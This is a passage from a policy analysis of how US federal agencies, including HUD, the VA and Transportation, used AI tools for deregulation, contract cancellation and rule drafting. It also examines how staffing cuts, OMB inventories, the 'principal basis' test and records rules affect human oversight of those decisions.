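The required explanation also changes the standard for keeping a rule, because a reviewer may believe that a section is useful without being able to show that it is essential. DOGE allowed reviewers to flag a section for substantive revision instead of deletion only "as a last resort". Disagreements led to a further discussion with DOGE, which lawyers would join "when they are available".

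The spreadsheet had columns where the policy and legal teams could record that they had finished their review, but DOGE explained that these were for the department's own tracking and that the software did not refer to them. The software could therefore draft a notice for a section that nobody had marked as reviewed. A lawyer would still have had to edit that notice and send it on, so the safeguard against deleting a section that nobody had read was the lawyer's attention.

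An elected government is entitled to set a default. Old rules often survive because nobody has a reason to look at them, and legislatures sometimes deal with this by passing laws that expire unless renewed. In that sense, the default moved influence from HUD's programme staff to other people, those who wrote the model's instructions. But an official deciding whether to renew an expiring rule can start from the rule and its record, whereas HUD's reviewers using SweetREX started from a finished argument for deleting the rule, much as Niu's Ming emperor started from a secretary's draft.

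The instructions may also have biased the model's output. A person familiar with the information requests told FedScoop that language models tend to produce the outcome their users prefer, so prompts written by people who want deregulation will produce more of it. Outsiders can't check how strong any such effect was. The slide headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance" was released with no content except a reference to Exemption 5, which lets the government withhold internal deliberations.

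Goodwin and Salem, in Notice & Comment, also see a legal problem. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must give reasons for its rules and must not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. If such a factor influenced the model's output, HUD would have relied on it without knowing. They want agencies to negotiate for information about how a model was trained, though the usual rules for buying commercial software make this difficult. But training data alone would reveal little about why a model flagged a particular housing rule. The full instructions and the model's output for that rule would be more useful to a court, and the government already has both.

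### DOGE's claims and their status

Most of the figures for the project come from a DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025, which the Washington Post obtained. Thubron summarised the Post's report in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The figure for public comments comes from the slides HUD released.

| DOGE's claim | Kind of claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Review 200,000 federal regulations and delete about 100,000 by January 2026 | Goal | In July 2025 the White House said it had approved no single plan |
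| Decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's rules in under two weeks | Work done | Staff confirmed that HUD used the tool, but nobody has publicly linked a repeal to it |
| The tool wrote "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Work done | The claim names no rules |
| Analyse more than 100,000 comments in 0.2 hours | Forecast | The slide dates this feature 1 August 2025 |
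| Save $1.5 trillion a year | Forecast | Depends on deleting half of all regulations |

The 1,083 decisions include decisions to keep a section as well as decisions to repeal one. Reading the sections at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours, which three people could manage in two weeks, so the speed doesn't prove that nobody read them. Without knowing how many people took part, we can't tell whether they had time to think about each decision.

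The savings estimate is weaker. DOGE put the annual cost of complying with federal regulations at $3.1 trillion and the saving at about half of that. It seems to have assumed that deleting half the regulations would remove half the cost. But the tool was supposed to look for rules that no statute requires, and those aren't necessarily the expensive ones.

Accounts differ on how long the comment analysis takes with AI. The released slide allows 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, for more than 100,000 comments, down from 10 hours without AI. Jacobin's figure of less than half an hour is consistent with this, but FedScoop reported 2.4 hours, down from 36. That reduction is a 93 per cent saving and a 15-fold increase in output, the same two figures the slide gives for the whole process from legal research to final rule. FedScoop's 2.4 hours therefore probably covers the whole process, not just the comments.

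In either case the baseline was unrealistically short. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly. A longer baseline would make the claimed saving larger, but the error suggests that whoever prepared the slide did not know what the work involved.

According to Thubron, one HUD employee also said the tool's output claimed in several places that the people who wrote HUD's regulations had misunderstood the law, when the tool had misread complex language. To catch such a mistake, a reviewer must understand the statute well enough to recognize the misreading, and must then write the three or four sentences. The employee's account doesn't include an error rate, and HUD has not published one.

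According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, DOGE wanted agencies to finish their lists by 1 September 2025 and said the work would take them under four weeks. DOGE would then combine the lists into one covering half of all federal regulations, which it aimed to eliminate by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. Meeting that target would have meant repealing almost 500 rules a day from the date of the presentation.

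These documents show no sign that agencies had come close by the anniversary. In May 2026, FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents whether HUD had written or repealed any rule on SweetREX's recommendation. The Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, didn't make this clear either. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed the tool, and its public inventory of AI uses doesn't list it. HUD could therefore have repealed a rule on SweetREX's recommendation without anyone outside the department knowing the tool was involved.

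### Choosing contracts to cancel at Veterans Affairs

DOGE also used AI to help decide what the government should stop buying. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, had tens of thousands of contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, joined DOGE's team there on 17 March. He finished the first version of a contract review tool on his second day.

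ProPublica obtained the tool's code and the list of more than 2,000 contracts it had flagged, and reported on them in June 2025. The tool sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to a language model, with instructions to label the contract "MUNCHABLE" if the VA could do without it. The opening pages of a contract often contain only summary information, and the model received no explanation of how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires.

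The results contained obvious mistakes. The model valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases held the correct figures. Lavingia had told it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but hospitals also depend on many services that don't involve patients directly. In a companion article examining the instructions, ProPublica found that the model had flagged an internet connection as a result. The model also flagged a core part of the VA's purchasing system.

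Lavingia acknowledged the flaws and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow the code's output. He gave VA employees the list, with the flagged contracts at the top, and said no contract ended without human review. The department's press secretary said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times and the VA would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan. But VA staff told ProPublica the process was so opaque that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

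Some evidence of what human review meant at the VA comes from just before Lavingia's tool. In a 3 March press release, quoted in a Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee document, the department said its career experts could stop a cancellation if they thought it would harm veterans. However, an internal email from the same period limited staff to 255 characters, or about 40 words, when defending a contract. One employee recalled having only a few hours to respond. As at HUD, the department allowed people to object but made it hard for them to do so well.

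ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. That number alone doesn't show that the tool influenced the cancellations. The VA said that it had 76,000 contracts and had ended nearly 600 in total. If it had chosen those at random, they would have included about 16 of the 2,000 flagged contracts. The true overlap could be far larger than two dozen, because the department did not release its list of cancellations. With the full list, a statistician could quickly estimate the tool's influence.

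In other respects, this was one of the more open government uses of AI. Lavingia published a version of the code for others to use and improve, and contractors wrote to ask how to keep their contracts. Outsiders could therefore study the software closely, but the decisions it fed into remained hidden. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he gave an interview about his work.

### Drafting rules at Transportation

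SweetREX was mainly for deleting rules, while the Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write them. In December 2025 the department demonstrated a version of Gemini to more than 100 employees, ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on documents and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. Gemini produced a document resembling a proposed rule on a topic suggested by the audience, but one employee recalled that the actual regulatory text was missing.

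Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues at a meeting in January that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to OIRA in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

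Some employees expected their jobs to become proofreading. Proofreading a fluent but incomplete draft may be harder than it sounds, because the reader has to notice a missing exception or an overlooked case. Rule writers who have researched a topic themselves know what they left out and why. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law scholar at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools but warned that a lot of words do not add up to a high-quality decision.

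The plan had produced little that the public could inspect. One employee said that the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which had not yet been published. Zerzan described the department as the first agency fully able to draft rules with AI. But four senior technology officials in the administration were unaware of any plan to do this more widely, and one dismissed such claims as marketing. Agencies that want to look advanced may overstate how much they delegate to AI, so a monitor would have to check their reports for overstatements as well as omissions.

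### Fewer people to do the reviewing

All these arrangements rely on staff to catch the software's errors, and the government cut its staff at the same time. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, reports in *Workforce Changes* that the workforce shrank by 258,108 people between 20 January 2025 and September 2026, although some defence data for the last month was incomplete. About 141,000 employees took deferred resignation, which offered several months' paid leave in return for quitting.

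OPM's figure is departures minus new hires, and far more people left than it shows. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Historic Exodus Under Trump Revealed* (McHardy, 2026) reports a Washington Post analysis that counted about 426,000 full-time employees who left in Trump's first 18 months, or almost one in five. Around 85 per cent of them resigned or retired. Total departures may matter more for human review, because a new lawyer who fills a vacancy lacks the knowledge of the person who left.

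Most of the reduction came in the first year. *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved* (Rowland, 2026) cites a government watchdog's finding that the civilian workforce fell by 11.3 per cent in 2025. The overall numbers have since stabilised, but *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) reports, from OPM's monthly data, that staffing in particular jobs has not recovered. In 2026, attorneys were quitting at nearly twice the highest rate seen before 2025. Agencies have filled some of the gaps, according to an analysis described in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). OPM disputed the analysis, pointing out that by the same count about 85 per cent of the people who took the deferred resignation offer were not replaced.

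Losses were heavy among the staff SweetREX depended on. Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026), a critical history of the initiative by a Washington watchdog group, cites a Bloomberg report that HUD's Office of General Counsel had lost 39 per cent of its staff by June 2025, including many managing attorneys. If the office's workload stayed the same, those who remained had about 64 per cent more work each, even before the software began to produce drafts. ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees by January 2026, including more than 100 attorneys.

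The VA's disability claims offices are even closer to the benefits office example. Haddad found that about 2,600 claims examiners had left since January 2025 and that the VA hired six between January and August 2026, when it would usually hire about 1,000. In March 2025, DOGE officials proposed consolidating the claims department by relying more on AI, according to documents that ProPublica obtained. If the VA expanded its use of AI in claims, fewer experienced examiners would be available to check the results, though this evidence doesn't show that AI now decides veterans' claims.

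Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the government without the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas thinks AI tools should do the work and then report back.

Under Rojas's conditions, AI agents should have minimal privileges and a narrow role. They should run without a person only where an agency has a sound framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency should also monitor its networks and tools continuously. These are sensible protections against an agent that leaks data or damages a system. They would do much less to protect an applicant whose claim an agent wrongly rejects, because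 an agent can make a bad decision without exceeding its privileges.

Rojas was speaking mainly about IT and security, and did not announce a policy for benefits or regulations. Another speaker, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. Still, Rojas's remark makes explicit a possibility that official assurances tend to leave out, which is that an agency can keep a rule requiring a person to review every output after it has lost the staff to do it. The agency then has to slow down, let the reviews become a formality or, as Rojas suggested, drop the rule, which at least makes the change visible.

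### The administration's case

The administration's main argument was that regulation costs too much and that repealing it by hand takes too long. Trump had promised large cuts to federal rules during the campaign, and Bravender (2025), in *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*, reports that Trump ordered the swift repeal of "unlawful regulations". He gave agencies 60 days to list rules for repeal, but many departments missed the deadline, according to DOGE's slides. Agencies also had to remove ten rules for every new one. On this argument, SweetREX let a department carry out an elected president's instruction that its staff couldn't otherwise fulfil in time.

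That argument about human influence is serious, because voters influence regulation partly through the president they elect, and a civil service too slow to act on the election result weakens that influence. But voters also elect Congress, whose statutes the rules carry out. A tool that misreads a statute may serve the president's policy at the expense of a law an earlier Congress passed, so the quality of the legal review matters to both sides.

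Lavingia similarly said that nobody could review 90,000 VA contracts by hand in 30 days, but the administration chose that deadline. A government can create the need for automation by setting a deadline that people can't meet, and then cite that need as a reason to automate.

In other cases AI may do work that nobody was doing. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) describes a system that would collect the invoice or contract behind every payment HUD's grant recipients make to their suppliers. HUD sends out roughly $77 billion a year, and its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told senators that the department doesn't know how recipients spend the money. Officials never read these invoices, so they lose no influence when software does. The risk comes later, if HUD withholds money because of what the software flags and a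 small housing charity can't afford to contest the result.

DOGE also promised HUD that programme groups would be "in control of every decision", that lawyers would edit every document and that automation would free both for more valuable work. However, the Washington Post, quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, wrote that under DOGE's 1 July presentation the cuts would come "mostly through the automated tool with some staff feedback". Both descriptions can be accurate, because staff can approve every document while changing very few, as in the benefits office whose caseworkers sign every draft and change two in 1,000.

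### How much the software decided

DOGE's documents are good evidence of how it designed the process and what it intended, because it wrote them to instruct and persuade colleagues and had no reason to exaggerate how strongly the process favoured deletion. They don't show how HUD's staff responded. Some reviewers may have defended hundreds of sections and others selected AGREE for every one.

Unlike the benefits office that discards its drafts, HUD could use its spreadsheet to answer part of this question. Each row had fields for the model's recommendation, the reviewer's response, any explanation and the reviewer's email address. If staff filled in the spreadsheet as DOGE asked and HUD kept the completed files, it could count how often staff disagreed with the model, and compare the first and last hundred rows to see whether reviewers became less critical over time. It could also match the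 sections they agreed to delete with the rules it later repealed.

As in the benefits office, a low rate of disagreement in those counts wouldn't show whether the recommendations were good or the reviewers were inattentive. Experiments on reviewers in other public offices give some idea of what a proper test at HUD might find.

The public record lacks a list of the contracts the VA cancelled and the reasons for each. Democrats in Congress pressed the department for details without success. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King then cited ProPublica's reporting in asking the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate the cancellations and AI's role in them.

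## What agencies disclose about their AI, and what auditors found missing

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, called an AI use case inventory. An outsider who wants to know whether HUD or the VA used AI in a decision would normally start there. The inventories are the closest thing the United States has to an official measure of delegation to AI, but agencies write the entries themselves, decide which uses carry serious risks and choose, within limits, what to leave out.

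### How agencies report on themselves

President Trump first required agencies to list their unclassified, non-sensitive uses of AI, current and planned, in Executive Order 13960 of December 2020. Congress put the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out the president's policies inside the government, issues detailed instructions. Its current policy is memo M-25-21 of April 2025, which replaced a 2024 Biden administration memo.

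OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to list uses at every stage from development to retirement, and to include a use when in doubt. But the exceptions are wide. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't report, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. An agency may also keep an entry off the public list if the law lets it withhold the information, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide errors. OMB still receives the withheld entries and can question them.

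Agencies can list 20 common uses of commercial AI without describing each one. These include writing first drafts of documents and summarising long reports. If caseworkers in the benefits office drafted disability decisions with a commercial chatbot, the office might report only that it uses AI for first drafts. If the office classed this use as high-impact, it would have to describe it separately and meet minimum safeguards such as testing and an impact assessment.

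The agency makes that classification itself. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), each agency's chief AI officer promotes adoption, maintains the inventory, sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact and oversees compliance with the safeguards. The officer can also waive a safeguard after explaining in writing that it would increase risk or interfere with critical operations. This arrangement builds in a conflict of interest, because the official who promotes AI also keeps the record of its risks. M-25-21 requires an independent review before an agency accepts the risks of a high-impact use, but not for uses the agency has classed as ordinary.

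For each high-impact use in full operation, the agency must answer nine questions about risk, including whether it tested the system and whether people can appeal. None of them covers how often officials change or reject the AI's output, so an agency could fill in the whole form accurately and reveal almost nothing about human influence.

### Why the reported growth varies

Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them, or 12 per cent, as high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the growth since 2024 at 105 per cent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at nearly 70 per cent.

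Government Executive and Brookings agree about 2025 but differ on how many uses there were in 2024. Government Executive used a 2024 total of 1,757. Brookings counted 351 risky uses that year and said they were 16.5 per cent of the total, which implies about 2,130 uses. The smaller figure probably comes from an early version of the 2024 list, which agencies later added to.

Even 70 per cent overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA's total rose from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use of AI hadn't changed much. The Department of Energy's total rose by 330 per cent, to 340 uses. Officials at both agencies had told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because new guidance clarified what counted as research, which made that year's baseline unusually low.

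| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Executive's baseline | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Baseline implied by Brookings | about 2,130 | 3,611 | about 70% |
| The same, without NASA | about 2,110 | 3,186 | about 51% |
| The same, without NASA or Energy | about 2,030 | 2,846 | about 40% |

Growth of 40 per cent is still fast, but the number of entries is a poor guide to how many decisions agencies have delegated, because an entry can describe either a tool that one office is testing or software that affects millions of claims. Among the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent were pilots or at an earlier stage. Brookings also warns that the lists don't account for AI that DOGE introduced.

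Agencies differ widely in how often they apply the high-impact label. The VA applied it to 215 of its 367 uses, and those 215 are almost half of the government's high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most uses, 447, but labelled very few of them high-impact. This may be because most of its tools do office work, or because it reads the definition more narrowly than the VA does.

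### From "significantly influence" to "principal basis"

The test for risky AI changed between 2024 and 2025, but less than Brookings's account suggests. Brookings says that agencies had to give details in 2024 of uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and in 2025 of uses that serve as the principal basis for them. But the 2024 memo also used the phrase "principal basis". *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) quotes it from the Biden administration's requirements for AI that affects people's rights, and stresses how much of the 2024 memo the Trump administration kept.

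The 2024 memo listed uses of AI that agencies had to presume were risky unless they could justify an exception. A legal commentary on Mondaq quotes the employment entry, which covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced matters such as pre-employment screening. The 2025 list still covers hiring, but the presumption now applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed area without meeting the definition.

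Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the 2024 memo, told FedScoop that the phrase makes little technical sense because high-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides. Friedler thinks the phrase confuses some officials and gives others a loophole, and that it is much easier to judge whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test is clearer, but it would also cover software that corrects the spelling of a refusal letter, so agencies would spend time assessing tools that pose little risk.

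OMB's definition refers to "a principal basis", so it can cover an AI tool even when the decision also rests on something else. People often write this as "the principal basis". An agency that reads it that way can exempt a tool by pointing to any other important ground for the decision.

### An example with 10,000 files

In a hypothetical case, an agency receives 10,000 benefit applications, and an AI system recommends granting or refusing each one. Officials change 200 of the recommendations, or 2 per cent, and then sign the decisions.

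As in the benefits office, a change rate of 2 per cent could mean that the recommendations are good or that officials are inattentive, so it doesn't settle whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decisions. The hours officials spend on the files can help settle this. If it takes 30 minutes to read a file properly, 10,000 files need 5,000 hours. If the officials spent only 700 hours on them, they read at most 1,400 files properly. It is hard to see what else the decisions on the other 8,600 or more could rest on besides the recommendations.

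To find out how much influence the officials still have, the agency could have experienced staff decide a random sample of 500 files without the recommendations. Depending on how often they disagree with the system, the same 200 changes mean very different things:

| Officials disagree with the AI in the sample | Expected disagreements in 10,000 files | Decisions changed | Share of disagreements in which the official's view prevailed |
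|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The last column gives the highest possible share, which would occur if every change fell among the expected disagreements. In the bottom row, at least 800 applicants receive the AI's answer instead of the one an official working alone would have given.

Some of those 800 cases would also have come out differently if a different official had decided them. If two officials deciding separately disagree on 6 per cent of files, ordinary inconsistency accounts for much of the 10 per cent gap. The AI may also be right more often than the officials when the two disagree, in which case applicants have benefited from the officials' loss of influence.

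People can influence the decisions without reviewing any files. If managers rewrite the criterion for back pain and 1,500 recommendations change, they affect far more applicants than the reviewers do. This shifts influence from many caseworkers to a few managers, much as DOGE's instructions did at HUD. The principal-basis test doesn't capture this shift because it only concerns the grounds for individual decisions.

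### The personnel office's advice on hiring

OPM applied the test to hiring in August 2026. In a memo to agency heads, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director warned that agencies may be harming hiring by failing to adopt AI (Kupor, 2026). According to OPM, the government takes an average of 87 days to hire someone, against a target of 80. OPM blamed part of the slow adoption of AI on agencies reading the high-impact standard too cautiously.

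Kupor lists four kinds of use that OPM considers generally not high-impact:

- drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions
- helping officials evaluate applicants, for example by screening résumés and summarising candidates
- checking a file for missing documents before a job offer
- analysing completed hiring as a whole

Hiring is one of the AI uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, so an agency that disagrees must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer. OPM provides sample wording for this explanation.

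Kupor argues that whether a use is high-impact depends on what justifies the decision. If an official reviews the applicant's documents, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the justification is the official's review, not the AI's output. If officials in practice approve the output without independently reviewing the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, even if its procedures include a review. The same would apply if an official's written reasons for rejecting someone merely restated the AI's.

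Under OPM's reading, the agency in the 10,000-file example whose officials spent 700 hours would therefore have a high-impact system. That reading is stricter than the common shorthand that a tool isn't high-impact if a person makes the decision.

The test still leaves out a good deal of influence. An official may read the AI's unfavourable summary, then read the application with it in mind, find real weaknesses and cite them. The record justifies the rejection, yet the official might have invited the applicant to an interview if they hadn't seen the summary. Kupor wants officials to make sure they would reach the same result from the source documents, but someone who has already seen the summary can't easily tell whether they would have. The old wording about significant influence would have covered this case.

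Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made a similar objection in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but was most struck by the treatment of applicant evaluation, where AI summaries and recommendations will probably strongly influence who gets the job. A high-impact label would require the agency to test such a tool, assess its effects and monitor it, but wouldn't ban it, as Kupor also reminds agencies.

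Whether a use is high-impact depends on how officials behave once they have the tool, but the agency classifies it beforehand, based on a written workflow. If the agency decides that officials will review each record independently, it avoids the monitoring that M-25-21 would otherwise require. Kupor asks agencies to check the AI's accuracy on samples and to revisit the classification if audits show that the reviews aren't working. But checking that sampled summaries are correct doesn't show whether anyone read the documents behind them.

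OPM also has an interest in the classification because it makes the government's hiring rules, oversees how agencies hire, and is adding AI features to the hiring software they use. It presents its assessments as its own views, developed in consultation with OMB, and leaves each agency responsible for the final classification.

### What outsiders found in the inventories

Brookings tried to follow individual uses from one year to the next and could match more than 1,000 entries by agency and name, including 207 that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024. Agencies kept the high-impact label for 175 of these and dropped it for 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded uses include software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the change by saying the AI wasn't the principal basis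 for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label.

Agencies kept most labels after the change of administration, at least where outsiders could check. But Brookings couldn't trace 144 of the 351 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024. Agencies may have retired, merged or renamed them. OMB's form includes a permanent identifier for each use, which would make this easy to check, but OMB lets agencies delete that column from the lists they publish.

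The 2025 lists also include 110 uses in presumed high-impact categories that agencies decided weren't high-impact, about one for every four they did label high-impact. FedScoop reports that many agencies gave the principal-basis test as their reason. Outsiders can at least see from these entries which judgements to question.

Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A use counted towards that figure if even one of nine answers was blank, and a blank doesn't prove that the safeguard was missing. Agencies published their lists by late January and had until 3 April to put the safeguards in place, so some may have had nothing to report yet. Several agencies revised their lists around the April deadline, adding detail and in some cases removing the high-impact label, which also removed the obligation to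 have the safeguards.

Brookings relied on what agencies had published. An auditor with access to internal files can also look for tools that aren't on any list, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS's internal list had 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. The agency had marked 65 of them as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, so even a complete and accurate public list would have shown fewer than half.

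The internal list was also incomplete. GAO found that it omitted several AI tools that IRS officials said the agency had under contract to help build criminal cases. Other tools were listed late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on software to detect employees who might be insider threats, but didn't list it until June 2025. More than a quarter of entries didn't explain how the tool would benefit the agency. The agency had little reason to hide this, which suggests that some of the gaps came from carelessness.

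GAO traced much of the problem to weak quality checks and poor internal communication. Officials in the IRS's research and analytics group also said they had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, and the agency had no plan for replacing their skills, even though it intended to use more AI. The audit took almost two years, and the list GAO examined was nine months old when the audit was published in March 2026.

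The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small companies with loans and contracts, published no inventory until March 2026. Its officials couldn't tell GAO why, because they had no documentation and the staff responsible had changed, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report from May. In March 2025, the agency had paused its AI use, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, to review it against new executive orders.

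In September the SBA's inspector general found that the new inventory omitted a pilot. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the software was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and that the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot. The inspector general believed the use was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the software could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

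HUD's AI inventory omits SweetREX, FedScoop reported, although HUD's staff had used the tool. No auditor has explained the omission. HUD may have concealed the tool or treated it as DOGE's project. HUD may also have followed OMB's instructions, which define a retired use as one that was in the previous year's inventory. A tool that an agency starts using after one inventory and drops before the next therefore never has to appear. DOGE expected agencies to finish their SweetREX reviews within weeks, so a yearly inventory can miss a great deal of delegation.

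GAO looked for missing and inaccurate entries, Brookings counted labels and blanks, and the inspector general reviewed governance, but none of them measured how much humans influenced the final decisions. To measure that, an auditor would need both the AI's outputs and the final decisions, and agencies may not have kept the outputs.

### Which AI materials agencies must keep

The National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains when AI materials count as federal records that an agency must preserve. Under the guidance, using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a record. Whether the material counts as a record depends on what officials do with it afterwards, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it to colleagues or saving it in an agency system for official business.

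| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| An output saved in an agency system and used for official business | Record |
| A saved prompt that an employee circulates to colleagues | Record |
| A log of AI activity that the agency uses in an investigation | Record |
| A log that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder | Not a record |
| Research results that nobody uses | Not a record |

An AI draft that a caseworker relies on would probably be a record, but the benefits office might not have to keep it for long. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If the draft counts as intermediary, the office could delete it once the caseworker had signed the decision. Doing so would comply with the guidance, but the office would lose the evidence of what the caseworker changed.

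The National Archives has practical reasons for this approach. Agencies have never had to keep every rough note, and storing every chatbot exchange would be expensive and could expose private information. But a person's rough draft usually shows the thinking of whoever wrote the final version, whereas an AI draft shows what someone or something else contributed, which a monitor of delegation needs to know.

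Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The guidance says agencies' record-keeping policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress, and agencies are free to keep more than the minimum. But each agency decides which of its AI materials are records, and some AI products let users switch the activity log on or off. OPM's test for hiring depends on a documented record of the official's independent judgement. If an agency kept the official's reasons but discarded the AI's, nobody could tell whether the official had copied the AI's.

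### Concealment, confusion or too few staff

Most of the unusual changes in the totals are due to shifting definitions. NASA's list shrank and then grew more than twentyfold because of how the agency counted research. According to GAO, the IRS had to include all regression models, a basic statistical tool, in 2023 but not in 2024. These changes make comparisons between years unreliable, but they don't explain why an agency would omit a tool for building criminal cases.

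Confusion causes some errors in both directions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined, and two of the agencies had listed software that they later decided wasn't AI. OPM thinks agencies have applied the high-impact label too often in hiring, while Anex-Ries and Friedler worry that agencies apply it too rarely. Officials who don't understand the test for the label could easily make both mistakes.

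Thin staffing is a good fit as an explanation for the SBA's missing inventories, since nobody there could reconstruct why they were missing. The shortage may get worse. Brookings counted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 listings for full-time roles requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to its April 2026 study. There may still be a conflict of interest, because the executive branch chose to cut staff while it pressed agencies to adopt more AI, and it decided who would be left to compile the inventories.

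The evidence for deliberate concealment is weak, and none of these audits reports that an official hid a tool on purpose. The more worrying errors do tend to suit the agencies. The missing tools at the IRS, the SBA and HUD concerned criminal cases, suspected fraud and the repeal of rules, and four times as many labels disappeared as appeared in the entries Brookings matched. But auditors look hardest for sensitive omissions, and a narrower presumption would lead even honest agencies to remove more labels than they add. A better test would be whether agencies dropped the label mainly from tools that would have been expensive or awkward to bring up to standard, but nobody has published that comparison.

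An agency can avoid a good deal of work without concealing anything if it applies the principal-basis test in good faith but resolves each doubtful case in its own favour. The SBA's dispute with its inspector general is the clearest example, because both SBA managers and the inspector general looked at the same pilot, but only the SBA would have had to apply the safeguards.

Much of the record also suggests that governments can report on themselves. Brookings found that the number of agencies contributing to the inventories rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, and that the number of listed uses grew fivefold. The second Trump administration kept the inventories even though it revoked Biden's main order on AI, and some agencies published separate lists of their commercial AI products for the first time. The government would be very unlikely to have expanded these lists if it were trying to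 hide its delegation to AI.

Agencies have mostly accepted auditors' criticism. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and the SBA agreed with one from GAO and six from its inspector general. Of the 19 agencies that received recommendations in 2023, ten agreed with theirs and only one rejected its outright. But agreement has not always led to a prompt fix. The Department of Homeland Security agreed in 2023 to complete its inventory, and GAO found gaps in the next version it sent. In GAO's May 2026 report, the SBA agreed to set up procedures for reporting its AI uses, but in September its inspector general still had to recommend a process for collecting information on those uses. The inspector general will close that recommendation only when the agency provides evidence that it has acted.

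## Statistical studies of governments overseeing governments

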